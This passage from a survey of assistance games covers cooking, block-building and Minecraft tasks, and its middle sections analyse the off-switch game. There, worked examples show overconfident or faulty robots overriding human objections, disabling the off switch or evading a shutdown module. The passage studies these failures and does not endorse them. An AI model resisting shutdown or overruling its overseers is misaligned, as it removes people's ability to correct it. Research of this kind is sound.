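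Malik and colleagues reduce this to |B|, which is 3 in the example regardless of the number of recipes. Their method uses *conditional plans*, which specify the robot's action now and its response to whatever the cook does. A plan might be to prepare meat, then add a second slice of bread if the cook prepares bread, or more tomatoes if the cook prepares tomatoes. The cook knows the recipe and can see the kitchen, so once the planner has fixed the robot's plan, it can calculate the value of each of the cook's actions and keep only the best one. It does not need to search through rules for the cook.

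In symbols, let σ be a plan that starts with robot action b, and let σ(a) be the rest of the plan after the cook does a. The value of the cook's action is

Q(s, a, σ; θ) = Σ T(s′ | s, a, b) × V(s′, σ(a); θ),

where the sum is over possible next states, and the modified Bellman update is

V(s, σ; θ) = R(s; θ) + γ × max over a of Q(s, a, σ; θ).

Malik and colleagues prove that this still finds the optimal policy and cuts the time and memory for each step by a factor of |A|^|Θ|.

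The update also makes it easy to drop the assumption of a perfect cook. The planner replaces the maximum with an average of the Q-values, weighted by the probability π(a | Q) that the cook takes each action. Any rule that depends on the Q-values can serve as π, such as the Boltzmann rule or a rule by which the cook takes the best action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. This excludes habits unrelated to value, so Malik and colleagues had to add a small reward for waiting to simulate a cook who waited too often.

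With two ingredients and two recipes, the new method cut exact planning time from 4.4 seconds to 0.07. With three recipes, it cut the time from 395 seconds to 0.11, a speedup of about 3,500 times. With four or more, the old method used up 16 gigabytes of memory and failed, while the new one took less than half a second even for six. When a third ingredient was added, the old method had not finished after two hours, and the new one took five seconds.

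Approximate planners also improved. POMCP estimates values by simulating many plays of the game. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 simulated plays, its average value was 0.43 with the old update and 0.63 with the new one, though results varied widely between runs. PBVI calculates values for only a sample of beliefs. With five ingredients and an hour of computing, its value was 0 with the old update and the maximum of 0.9025 with the new one. Even so, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* considers this kind of planning too slow for a robot that is already at work, and avoids it in a special class of games that the next section describes.

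Waiting is again a signal in the solutions. The choice between soup and a sandwich comes from Malik and colleagues' paper, where the robot starts by preparing meat. At the equilibrium, a cook who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Someone working alone would only lose time by doing nothing, but here preparing any useful ingredient might mislead the robot about the meal.

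### Who has to do the teaching

In a simulation with four recipes, Malik and colleagues also paired cooks with robots that expected a different kind of cook. Cooks who taught got the right meal 96% to 100% of the time with three of the four robots, and about 75% of the time with the fourth, which expected a noisy cook who didn't teach. Perfectly rational cooks who didn't teach succeeded 67% to 74% of the time, and noisy ones 36% to 48%. The cook's behaviour therefore mattered much more than the robot's expectations. A literal robot that expected a perfectly rational cook did as well with teaching cooks as the pragmatic robots, which fits Milli and Dragan's finding that literal robots can work well with people who teach.

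The paper includes a pilot study with 12 people, most of them with a technical background. Each cooked with two virtual robots in games that lasted two steps. They knew that one robot was a "student" that expected teaching (the pragmatic robot) and that the other was an "observer". Across all games, the pragmatic robot did only marginally better (p = 0.08). The robots did about equally well with two, three or four recipes, but the pragmatic robot was clearly better with five. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it.

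The result for five recipes is based on 12 games with each robot. Many participants said they behaved much the same way with both robots, and one said she always tried to rule out wrong recipes as fast as possible. This suggests that people may teach without prompting. But in a two-step game the cook can easily see what the robot needs to know, and Malik and colleagues caution that people may find it harder to teach in longer tasks. Researchers still disagree about whether robots should expect teaching at all.

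### Red buttons, blue buttons

In an equilibrium, the robot's interpretations match the cook's signals, but there is no guarantee that both partners in a new pair will expect the same equilibrium. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who presses a red or a blue button to make a robot pick up a red or a blue object. Most people would expect the red button to mean the red object. The opposite convention works equally well if both players expect it, and neither then has a reason to change. If they expect different conventions, the robot picks up the wrong object every time, which is worse than ignoring the buttons and guessing.

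This is a *convention* in the philosopher David Lewis's sense, a regularity that sustains itself even though another would have worked as well. The teaching equations also allow several conventions. In the soup and sandwich example, the rounds of reasoning ended with bread indicating a sandwich with 75% probability. At a second fixed point, soup cooks always start with tomatoes, so bread indicates a sandwich for certain. Shafto and colleagues get a single answer by specifying where the reasoning starts, usually with a teacher who picks examples at random.

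The problem also arises when AI agents learn by playing with copies of themselves. In *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (2022), Ma, Liu and colleagues used a game in which one player shows a card to hint at which of the other player's cards is the target. Each card has a number and a letter. The researchers trained many agents separately, using a network that could compare the cards' features. Some agents learned to hint with the most similar card and others with the least similar one. When paired with partners they had not trained with, agents that shared a convention averaged 0.77 or 0.71, depending on the convention. Pairs with opposite conventions scored close to zero, below the 0.28 expected from guessing.

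Ten students then gave hints for the same game. From these hints, other students guessed the right card 75% of the time, and agents from the "similar" group, which had never seen human data, guessed it 77% of the time. Nothing in the rules favoured similar cards, so people brought that preference to the game themselves.

The economist Thomas Schelling called solutions that stand out in this way *focal points*. If two people have to name the same number between 1 and 100 without talking, they often choose 1, 50 or 100. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) notes that focal points usually depend on labels that have meaning outside the game, such as the colour of a button. A planner that represents the buttons only as action 1 and action 2 lacks the information to choose the convention a person would expect.

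Language models have learned many of these associations from text. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the questions from two earlier experiments with people, in which players succeed by giving the same answer. The models often coordinated at least as well as people. But when the instructions were to coordinate, people clearly beat a group of open-weight models on one of the two sets, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. More reasoning didn't help, and some models reasoned at length and then picked the first option in a shuffled list. When asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models matched or beat people.

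Experienced partners can also develop conventions that a newcomer would not know. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players cannot see their own cards and rely on hints from others. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, calculated how often each play should fail if hints had only their literal meaning under the rules. People's plays failed 26 percentage points less often than that, compared with 22 points for the most convention-reliant of the trained agents studied. The main difference was in hints that touch one card but refer to another, which people used well and the agents barely used. These players came from a community that publishes and teaches its conventions. The most convention-reliant agent still had a higher average score than the people, so a robot can be good at a game and miss part of what a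 human partner is telling it.

### A person who has to guess what the robot believes

The first of the four equations assumes that the cook knows the robot's belief, but in a real kitchen the cook can only watch what the robot does. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) therefore give the simulated person an estimate of the robot's belief, which the person uses to decide what to do.

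The estimate comes from a *particle filter*, a standard way to track something hidden. The person starts with 100 guesses about the robot's belief, called particles. At each step, the method does three things:

1. It updates every guess as the robot would update its belief after the last pair of actions.
2. It gives each guess a weight according to how likely a robot with that belief would be to take the action the person has just seen.
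3. It draws a new set of 100 guesses, in which those with high weights appear several times and those with low weights tend to disappear.

If the robot reaches for the spinach, for example, a person who wants soup will think it less likely that the robot is confident of this. The person learns that the robot has the wrong idea and can choose an action to correct it.

The robot has no access to the person's estimate, so it uses its own belief to predict or interpret the person's actions, on the grounds that the estimate and the belief should eventually become equal. The robot therefore still relies on the unrealistic assumption that the new method removes from the person's side. Early on, when the estimate may be far off, the person may try to correct a belief the robot doesn't hold, and the robot can misinterpret that action.

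Li and colleagues tested the new method in a version of ChefWorld and on a grid where the two players move to collect rewards. They averaged the results of 10 runs of 200 steps each, with β = 1. They compared the new method with two versions of Malik and colleagues' method, one for a perfectly rational person and one for a noisy person, and with a method that learns from several agents at once. In ChefWorld, the new method gave the robot the most confidence in the true goal, followed by the version for a noisy person. The version for a perfectly rational person came last. The new method also earned the highest average reward in the larger kitchens, which had 8 recipes and 5 ingredients or 10 recipes and 6 ingredients.

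In a further ChefWorld test of 500 steps, Li and colleagues varied β. The person's estimate started out random, and the researchers recorded when it came to match the robot's belief.

| β | Steps until the estimate matched the robot's belief |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never |
| 1 | About 260 |
| 5 | About 140 |
| 10 | About 80 |

A person can know exactly what the robot believes while the robot is still wrong about the goal. When the person's rationality parameter β was 10, their estimate of the robot's belief matched its actual belief soonest, but the robot ended up less confident in the true goal than at β = 5. Li and colleagues suggest that highly rational people take fewer actions that teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' navigation robot also learned best from a teacher with an intermediate β.

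The time this takes is a more practical concern. At β = 1, the estimate needed about 260 steps to match, but the main comparisons stopped at 200. The advantage in those comparisons may therefore come from an estimate that was still partly wrong. A person would also have to keep the same preferences through many meals before the two beliefs matched. All the people in these experiments were simulated, and Li and colleagues did not test whether real cooks track a robot's beliefs in a similar way.

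## Blocks and the off switch: whether a person can correct a mistaken robot

A robot in the cooking game has many steps to find out that it is wrong about the meal. On a shorter task, the person may have only one action left. Lazarski and Fisac study such a task with four toy blocks in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026). They call a robot corrigible if the person can still steer it to the right result, whatever it believed at the start.

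The person wants one of two shapes. The low shape is two blocks high, with two more blocks at the side. The tall shape is three blocks high, with one more at the side. The person puts down the first block, but both shapes start that way, so the robot can't yet tell which one the person wants. The robot puts the second block on top, which is also right for both. The person then places the third block at the side or on top, and the robot sees this and places the fourth in either position. A correct placement adds 1 to the players' shared total, and a wrong one subtracts 1.

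| Person's block, then robot's | Reward if the person wants the low shape | Reward if the person wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

### A ceiling on what a literal robot can learn

A literal robot assumes that the person places the third block as if working alone. Someone building the low shape alone would always put it at the side. Someone building the tall shape alone needs one block in each place and could start with either, so the robot expects a side block half the time. If the robot's initial probability for the low shape is b, then after seeing a side block it becomes

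b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b).

With b = 0.2, this is 0.4 / 1.2, or about 0.33. The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it completes that shape by putting its own block on top. If the person puts the third block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape and completes it with a side block. A person who wants the low shape therefore cannot get it.

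The robot builds the low shape only if that shape's probability exceeds one half, which requires b > 1/3. A more careful person would not help, because the calculation already assumes a person who never makes mistakes. Lazarski (2026) describes this in *One Step to Alignment* as a hard bound on what the robot can infer, however rational the person is.

The same limit appears whenever an action is among the best for more than one goal. Suppose there are two goals and the person's action is one of k equally good actions for the true goal and one of m for the other. The robot's probability for the true goal is then at most mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). If k and m are equal, the robot learns nothing, as with the first block. If k is 1 and m is 5, a prior b of 0.2 can rise to 0.56, because someone with the other goal would have chosen this action only one time in five.

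### Four players in a chain

To exceed the ceiling, Lazarski and Fisac have the robot reason through a chain of four imagined players, each responding to the one before. This is a form of level-k reasoning, and a later section describes tests of it on people.

1. The *solitary person* builds as if the robot were not there.
2. The *naive robot* assumes that it is watching the solitary person. It chooses by the Boltzmann rule, so it sometimes makes mistakes.
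3. The *pedagogic person* predicts how the naive robot will respond to each placement, and chooses accordingly.
4. The *pragmatic robot* assumes that it is watching the pedagogic person. This is the robot that actually acts.

With the same prior of 0.2 and β = 1, the naive robot gives the low shape a probability of 1/3 after a side block. A second side block is then worth 2/3 on average and a top block 4/3, so the robot chooses the side 34% of the time. After a top block, the robot is certain of the tall shape. A side block is then worth 2 and a top block 0, but the robot still mistakenly chooses the top 12% of the time. The pedagogic person uses these percentages to work out the value of each placement.

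| Person's placement | Value if the person wants the low shape | Value if the person wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to start with the top block, because the naive robot would spoil the shape 34% of the time after a side block but only 12% of the time after a top block. A perfectly rational pedagogic person therefore starts with a side block only when they want the low shape. When the pragmatic robot sees a side block, the probability it assigns to the low shape rises from 20% to 100%, and it adds the second side block. The same happens with any prior above zero.

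This result depends on the naive robot's mistakes. If the naive robot never made any, someone who wanted the tall shape would get 2 from either placement, and someone who wanted the low shape would get 0 from either. Neither would have a reason to prefer one placement, so a side block would carry no extra meaning.

The person also has to be very reliable. In the example, the pragmatic robot's probability for the low shape after a side block depends on the person's β as follows:

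| Person's β | Probability of the low shape after a side block |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 95% |
| Perfectly rational | 100% |

At β = 1, the pragmatic robot does no better than the literal robot's best possible result and builds the wrong shape. To build the right one, it needs a person with a β of almost 3. If the designer makes the imagined naive robot much more reliable, with a β of 10, the person's β must be about 550, because the two placements then differ very little in value. Lazarski and Fisac show that the β required of the person grows exponentially with the naive robot's β when the prior is below 1/3.

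### When one round is enough

Fisac and colleagues' cooking equilibrium may take many rounds of reasoning to find. Lazarski and Fisac prove that the chain of four players is enough if the game meets two conditions. First, none of the pedagogic person's best actions for one goal can also be a best action for another. Second, after the person signals the goal, the team must still be able to get as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

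The proof is short. In the limit of perfect rationality, the person's action reveals the goal to the robot, so the team earns as much as a fully informed team could, and no other pair of policies can do better. Since both players receive the same reward, neither can gain by deviating alone, so the two policies are also an equilibrium. An algorithm can check the conditions and find the policies in time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions available to each player. This is about as fast as planning would be if the robot already knew the goal.

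Many games do not meet these conditions. In the paperclip game, signaling by making one of each item reduced the reward by 0.02 for a person with θ = 0.49. Each goal also needs at least one action of its own, so two placements can distinguish two shapes but not three. An action shared by several goals only narrows the list of possible goals, and Lazarski and Fisac leave that case to future work. Besides the proofs, their evidence consists of calculations for the two shapes, with no human participants.

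### When the person is not teaching

A pragmatic robot can misread a person who builds without trying to signal a goal. If that person wanted the tall shape but happened to start with the side block, the robot would take this as a request for the low shape and spoil the tower.

Milli and Dragan raised this objection in 2019, with the proof and the experiment on 60 people described earlier. The table shows how much this objection matters in the block game. It gives the share of games that end with the right shape when 20% of people want the low shape, the robot knows this, and nobody makes mistakes.

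| | Person who is not teaching | Person who teaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal robot** | 80% | 80% |
| **Pragmatic robot** | 60% | 100% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, which is right for the 80% of people who want it. The pragmatic robot is right for everyone who teaches. Among people who do not teach, it is right for all who want the low shape but only half of those who want the tall one. It does better than the literal robot overall only if more than half of people teach. If only 5% of people wanted the low shape, more than about 89% would have to teach. If the prior probability that a person wants the low shape were above 1/3, the two robots would act alike.

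A natural remedy is to give the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of people. Milli and Dragan tried one in which people teach with only some of their moves. An even mix of teaching and non-teaching moves predicted what real teachers did much better than assuming that people always teach or that they never do, but a robot that used it was no better at inferring what the teachers wanted.

They attribute this to a difference between predicting actions from goals and inferring goals from actions. Their example has two goals, three possible actions and nine observations. One model gives the observed actions four times the probability that another model does, but it gives the true goals a lower combined probability (12.5% against 14.8%). Only one of the three actions is consistent with both goals, and the model that predicts actions less well overall is better at inferring the goal when that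 action occurs. A designer who picks the model of human behavior with the best predictions may therefore build a worse assistant.

Lazarski and Fisac reply that even when the model of the person is inaccurate, a pragmatic robot responds more to what the person does, which gives the person more control and makes the robot less prone to overconfidence. Milli and Dragan's objection concerns how often the robot will be right with the people it is likely to meet, while this reply concerns whether a person who wants something unexpected can get it. In the block game, someone who wants the low shape can never get it from the literal robot, while someone who wants the tall shape can always get it from the pragmatic one by starting with the top, though they have to know to do this. Neither paper tested whether people would learn it after one or two failed attempts.

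### The off switch

A person can also correct a robot by switching it off, as long as the robot leaves the switch alone. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to interfere because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot that is unsure of its goal would leave the switch alone.

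In the off-switch game, a robot decides whether to take a particular action. The person knows what the action is worth to them, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, which includes disabling the switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by proposing the action and waiting while the person either allows it or switches the robot off. Both players receive the same reward.

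Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Deferring to a person who never errs has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. Deferring helps because the person's decision depends on what the action is worth. If the robot were instead switched off at random one time in five, deferring would be worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, less than the 4 it would expect from acting.

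Now let the person make the wrong choice with probability ε. The robot loses some good actions and carries out some bad ones, so deferring is worth

0.8 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.2 × ε × 20 = 8 − 12ε.

This is more than 4 only if ε is below 1/3. The limit becomes stricter as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Robot defers if ε is below |
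|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 − 12ε | 33% |
| 0.98 | 9.4 | 9.8 − 10.2ε | 3.9% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01ε | 0.2% |

A robot that is certain about what a person wants gains nothing by deferring to them, and it loses if the person ever errs. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) similarly find that, for several models of imperfectly rational people, a robot has a reason to leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

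Sometimes the robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

A fixed error rate is a crude model, since people usually take more care when more is at stake. The paper therefore also considers a Boltzmann-rational person, who makes mostly small mistakes. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the robot's next best option is

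Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, and π′ is how fast this probability rises with the action's value. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person's decision depends on the action's value, and this gain is larger when the robot is more uncertain. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. The robot defers when Δ is positive. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

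A designer could make the robot defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that this also made it less useful. The loss grew with the number of actions the robot had to choose from. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified.

### A confident robot with the wrong prior

The robot uses its own belief to decide whether to defer, and that belief may be wrong. Suppose a good action earns 10 and a bad one loses 20. The evidence justifies a probability of 0.8 that the action is good, but a badly chosen prior leads the robot to 0.98. The person errs 5% of the time, and the robot knows this. At 0.98, the robot defers only if the person errs less than 3.9% of the time, so it acts without asking and expects to earn 9.4. Acting actually earns 4 on average, while deferring would have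 earned 8 − 12 × 0.05 = 7.4.

The robot would go ahead even if the person objected. An objection would lower its probability that the action is good from 98% to 72%, so it would conclude that the person was probably mistaken and that going ahead still had an expected value of 1.6. If it had started at 80%, the objection would have lowered its probability to 17%, and it would have stopped.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, makes the same criticism using a programming error instead of a bad prior. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of robots, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. These robots calculate that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than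 the safe action, so they take the risky one whatever the person says and whatever they learn about θ.

In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the person loses 50. That is an average loss of 2.5, more than the person can gain in all the other cases. An off switch that the robot may ignore does not help, because the faulty robot expects to do better by carrying on. Carey notes that the earlier theorems do not apply, since they assume a correct belief about θ, and that a wrong prior would cause the same failure. The theorems give no guarantee when the rest of the system has gone wrong, which is when a designer most needs an off switch.

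*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a small rate of human error can stop a confident robot from deferring. An assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking Alice first has an expected value of 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better to book without asking. The error could also come from the assistant mishearing her.

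Neth also distinguishes learning from deferring. If the assistant could hear Alice's answer and then decide for itself, listening would never make it worse off. But at an error rate of 2%, it would book the hotel whatever she said. The off-switch game appealed to researchers partly because designers would not have to write down the correct reward function. Neth argues that designers have to choose the correct prior instead, which is presumably just as hard.

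### Replies to the criticism

In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) accept that a wrong model is a serious problem, but point out that any method can fail if implemented wrongly. To their knowledge, the researchers who proposed the assistance game never claimed it would keep a robot correctable under Carey's assumptions.

They also doubt that people want a robot that always defers. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be safe but almost useless. A robot that asked only when it was really uncertain would be better, provided that its uncertainty was well calibrated. Here they concede much of Carey's point, because a robot with a bad prior is not well calibrated.

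Freedman and Gleave find other ways that deference can fail, even when the robot's model is correct. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions. It proposes the first, and the person tells it to switch off. The robot now knows that the first action is bad, but the second may be good, so it does better to stay on and propose the second in the next round. Letting the person answer "wait" as well as "switch off" solves this problem, because choosing "switch off" then rules out both actions. Deference is harder to secure for long plans. People make more mistakes in judging them, which gives the robot more reason to overrule a refusal, and if the robot breaks a plan into small steps, it has to ask more often. Freedman and Gleave find it somewhat reassuring that when their robots fail, they typically pause or do something cautious, and seldom carry out the action that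 the person has just rejected.

A robot may also have good reason not to defer because it knows something the person does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate this with an assistant that has code for deleting files. The code suits either the old or the new version of an operating system, and only the assistant knows which. Only the person knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely.

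| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs the old version** | 3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs the new version** | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on an old system and agree on a new one, and the average reward is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about new code, which might crash the computer, and runs old code without asking, since old code can at worst fail harmlessly. The person in this example is perfectly rational, and the assistant has the right prior. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information, an obvious remedy, sometimes makes the best assistant defer less. But if either player can tell the other everything it has observed, the pair loses nothing by leaving the decision to the player who receives that information.

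The robot may also have sources of information other than the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) draws on this to argue that deference depends on the robot's other sources of information as well as its calibration.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a robot disobeys too often if its model of a person's preferences leaves out something the person cares about, and obeys more if the model includes irrelevant features. To reduce the risk of a wrong model, it recommends that designers include too many features rather than too few. It also proposes a test in which the robot follows orders for a fixed number of steps and checks how well its model predicts those orders. If the predictions are poor, the robot obeys from then on.

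Carey describes a robot that would pass this test and still be dangerous. Its software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always carries out the bad one. Its predictions look perfect while it follows orders, because it cannot distinguish an order for the good action from an order for the bad one. If the good action is switching off, the robot can ignore orders to do so forever.

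Carey prefers a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that overrides everything else. In the game with the sign error, this raises the expected reward from below zero to 0.9. The person asks for the safe action, gets it from the 90% of robots that work, and shuts down the rest. But if a faulty robot can avoid the situations in which the module works, it will, and the expected reward is negative again.

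Changing the robot's rewards does not reliably fix this. A large reward for shutting down makes even the working robots shut down. A reward equal to what the robot would have earned by continuing is meant to make it indifferent between shutting down and continuing, but then even a tiny advantage determines its choice. The robot accepts shutdown if avoiding the module slightly reduces its reward, but avoids the module if it can use the module's parts for something else. Carey thinks it is feasible to design an assistance game in which the robot has a small incentive to keep the module even when its prior and reward function are wrong, but leaves the design to later work.

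## Building houses in Minecraft: assistance with a vast number of possible goals

The kitchens in the earlier sections had at most 30 recipes, so a planner could keep a separate probability for each one. Most tasks that people want help with have far more possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether assistance games still work with that many goals, using a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of cubes. The person sees a transparent blueprint of the house they have to build, while the assistant sees only the blocks already there and what the person does.

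The world is a grid of 1,100 locations (11 × 10 × 10), each holding one of ten block types, including air. At every step, each player can do nothing, move in one of six directions, break a block, or place a block of a chosen type at a chosen location, for a total of about 12,000 actions. The paper's figure of over 20,000 also counts giving blocks to the other player, which is unnecessary in the experiments because blocks are unlimited. Players have a limited reach, so only a small share of these actions is possible at any moment.

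The reward parameter θ is the finished house, and there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The reward depends on the *edit distance* d(s, θ), the smallest number of blocks that the players would have to place or break to turn the current state s into the house θ. Both players receive

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ),

where s′ is the state after they act. A correct placement or removal therefore earns +1, and an incorrect one earns −1.

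The houses come from an earlier project in which people built whatever house they liked, and the assistant is tested only on houses it did not see in training. These houses have regularities, so the assistant can infer a lot about the rest of a house from a few blocks. It can also help before it knows much about the house, for example by digging the foundation, which requires far less information than adding the final decorations.

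### An assistant that learns to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues fix the policy of a simulated person, which turns the game into a POMDP for the assistant. They first try to solve it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning method. The assistant plays many games, and PPO makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected.

PPO easily learns to build a house that it can see, but when the house is hidden, the PPO assistant builds none of it. The simulated person places or breaks 203 blocks with this assistant, compared with 200 when working alone.

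The scoring explains much of this. If a placement has a probability p of being correct, its expected reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below one half. An untrained assistant is right much less often than that, so early in training it mainly learns that placing and breaking blocks loses points. Once it stops placing blocks, it can no longer learn from experience which placements are likely to be correct.

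The other signals are noisy. The shared reward includes points from the person's actions, which the assistant influences only indirectly. Even a good guess is sometimes wrong, and a game can last 1,500 steps. Laidlaw and colleagues tried removing the network's memory, rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and adding a training signal for choosing the right block type. Together, these changes raised the assistant's share of the house to 7.2%. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks is also dangerous, because it could then gain by stopping the person from building.

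### Predicting the house, then planning

With PPO, the assistant has to learn both what the house probably looks like and how to help build it from the same noisy score. AssistanceZero separates these two problems. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The search relies on the result and value of each move. In an assistance game, both depend on the hidden goal, so AssistanceZero's network also predicts the goal and the person's actions.

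The network reads the history h of the game so far and has four outputs:

- The *policy*, π(b | h), gives a probability for each action b that the assistant could take.
- The *value*, V(h), estimates the total future reward.
- The *goal prediction*, p(θ | h), gives the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house.
- The *human action prediction*, p(a | h), gives a probability for each action a that the person could take next.

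The assistant uses the goal prediction as its belief. A separate probability for every possible house would require 10⁴⁰⁰ numbers, but a probability for each of ten block types at 1,100 locations requires only 11,000. These probabilities do not capture how blocks depend on each other. If the walls are equally likely to be all stone or all wood, the network can only give each wall block a 50% chance of being stone. This does not affect the expected reward for the next block, and after the person places one stone block, the network can raise the probability of stone for the whole wall.

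The assistant uses this belief in a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible continuations of the game. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Choose the assistant's action b with the highest Q(h, b) + c × π(b | h) × √N(h) / (1 + N(h, b)). Here Q is the average result of b in earlier simulations, N(h) is the number of actions already tried from h, and N(h, b) is how many of those were b. The second term favours actions that the policy recommends but the search has rarely tried, and c sets its weight.
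2. Draw the person's action from the human action prediction.
3. Work out the new state and estimate the reward by averaging over the goal prediction.
4. Repeat from the new state until the search reaches a history it has not seen before. Estimate its value with V, and use the result to update Q for every action along the way.

For example, if the assistant believes a location has a 70% chance of being stone, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At 40%, the expected reward is −0.2, so waiting is better. The network also updates its belief after each simulated action by the person, which lets the search account for what the assistant might learn by waiting. After 100 simulations in training, or 20 in tests, the assistant favours the actions the search tried most often.

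Training alternates between playing games and adjusting the network to reduce a loss with five terms:

L = λ₁ KL(π_search ‖ π) + λ₂ (V − G)² − λ₃ log p(θ | h) + λ₄ KL(p(θ | h) ‖ p_old(θ)) − λ₅ log p(a | h)

KL is a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and the λs are weights.

| Term | Effect on the network |
|---|---|
| KL(π_search ‖ π) | Moves the policy towards the actions that the search preferred |
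| (V − G)² | Moves the value towards G, the discounted reward that followed |
| −log p(θ \| h) | Raises the probability of the true house, which the simulator supplies during training |
| KL(p(θ \| h) ‖ p_old(θ)) | Keeps the goal prediction close to the one made during play, so that the network does not overfit to recent houses |
| −log p(a \| h) | Raises the probability of the action that the simulated person took |

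With the same simulated person as before, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158. Together they completed 80% of the house on average, compared with 71% for the person alone. A version without memory built nothing useful. Surprisingly, the search mattered only in training. In tests, an assistant that used only the policy's output did just as well, apparently because the policy had learned what the search had found.

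### The person stays fixed

AssistanceZero looks for a best response to one fixed human model, not for the pair of policies that would work best together. In the paperclip game, this would produce a robot that responds well to an expert demonstrator, but without the gain that comes from teaching. More training for the robot cannot add that gain, because the person's policy has to change.

In the formal game, Laidlaw and colleagues let the person's policy depend only on the current state and θ. They cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form. But the optimal policies in that work also depend on the robot's belief, as does the person's optimal strategy in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. A person who ignores the assistant's belief cannot choose a block based on what it would teach the assistant.

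The simulated person can still react to what the assistant builds, for example by breaking a wrong block, and the assistant can learn from these reactions. Real people can also adapt to the finished assistant, just as a person who teaches can adapt to a literal robot.

Learning both policies together is possible in smaller games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game with many short rounds. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts, the assistant responds with one action, and both see the reward. With ten possible preferences and three actions for each player, there are already about 1.6 million pairs of policies. The paper gives efficient algorithms that, over many rounds, earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair would have earned. It also proves that no efficient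 algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity is false.

This limit applies to the worst case, and many games may be easier. In practice, the guarantee is harder to use because the person must also follow an algorithm that changes strategy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. AssistanceZero has no such guarantee, but it only requires the person to build as usual.

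### Eight models of a builder

If the assistant trains with only one simulated person, it matters a great deal how realistic that person is. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models, using recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint.

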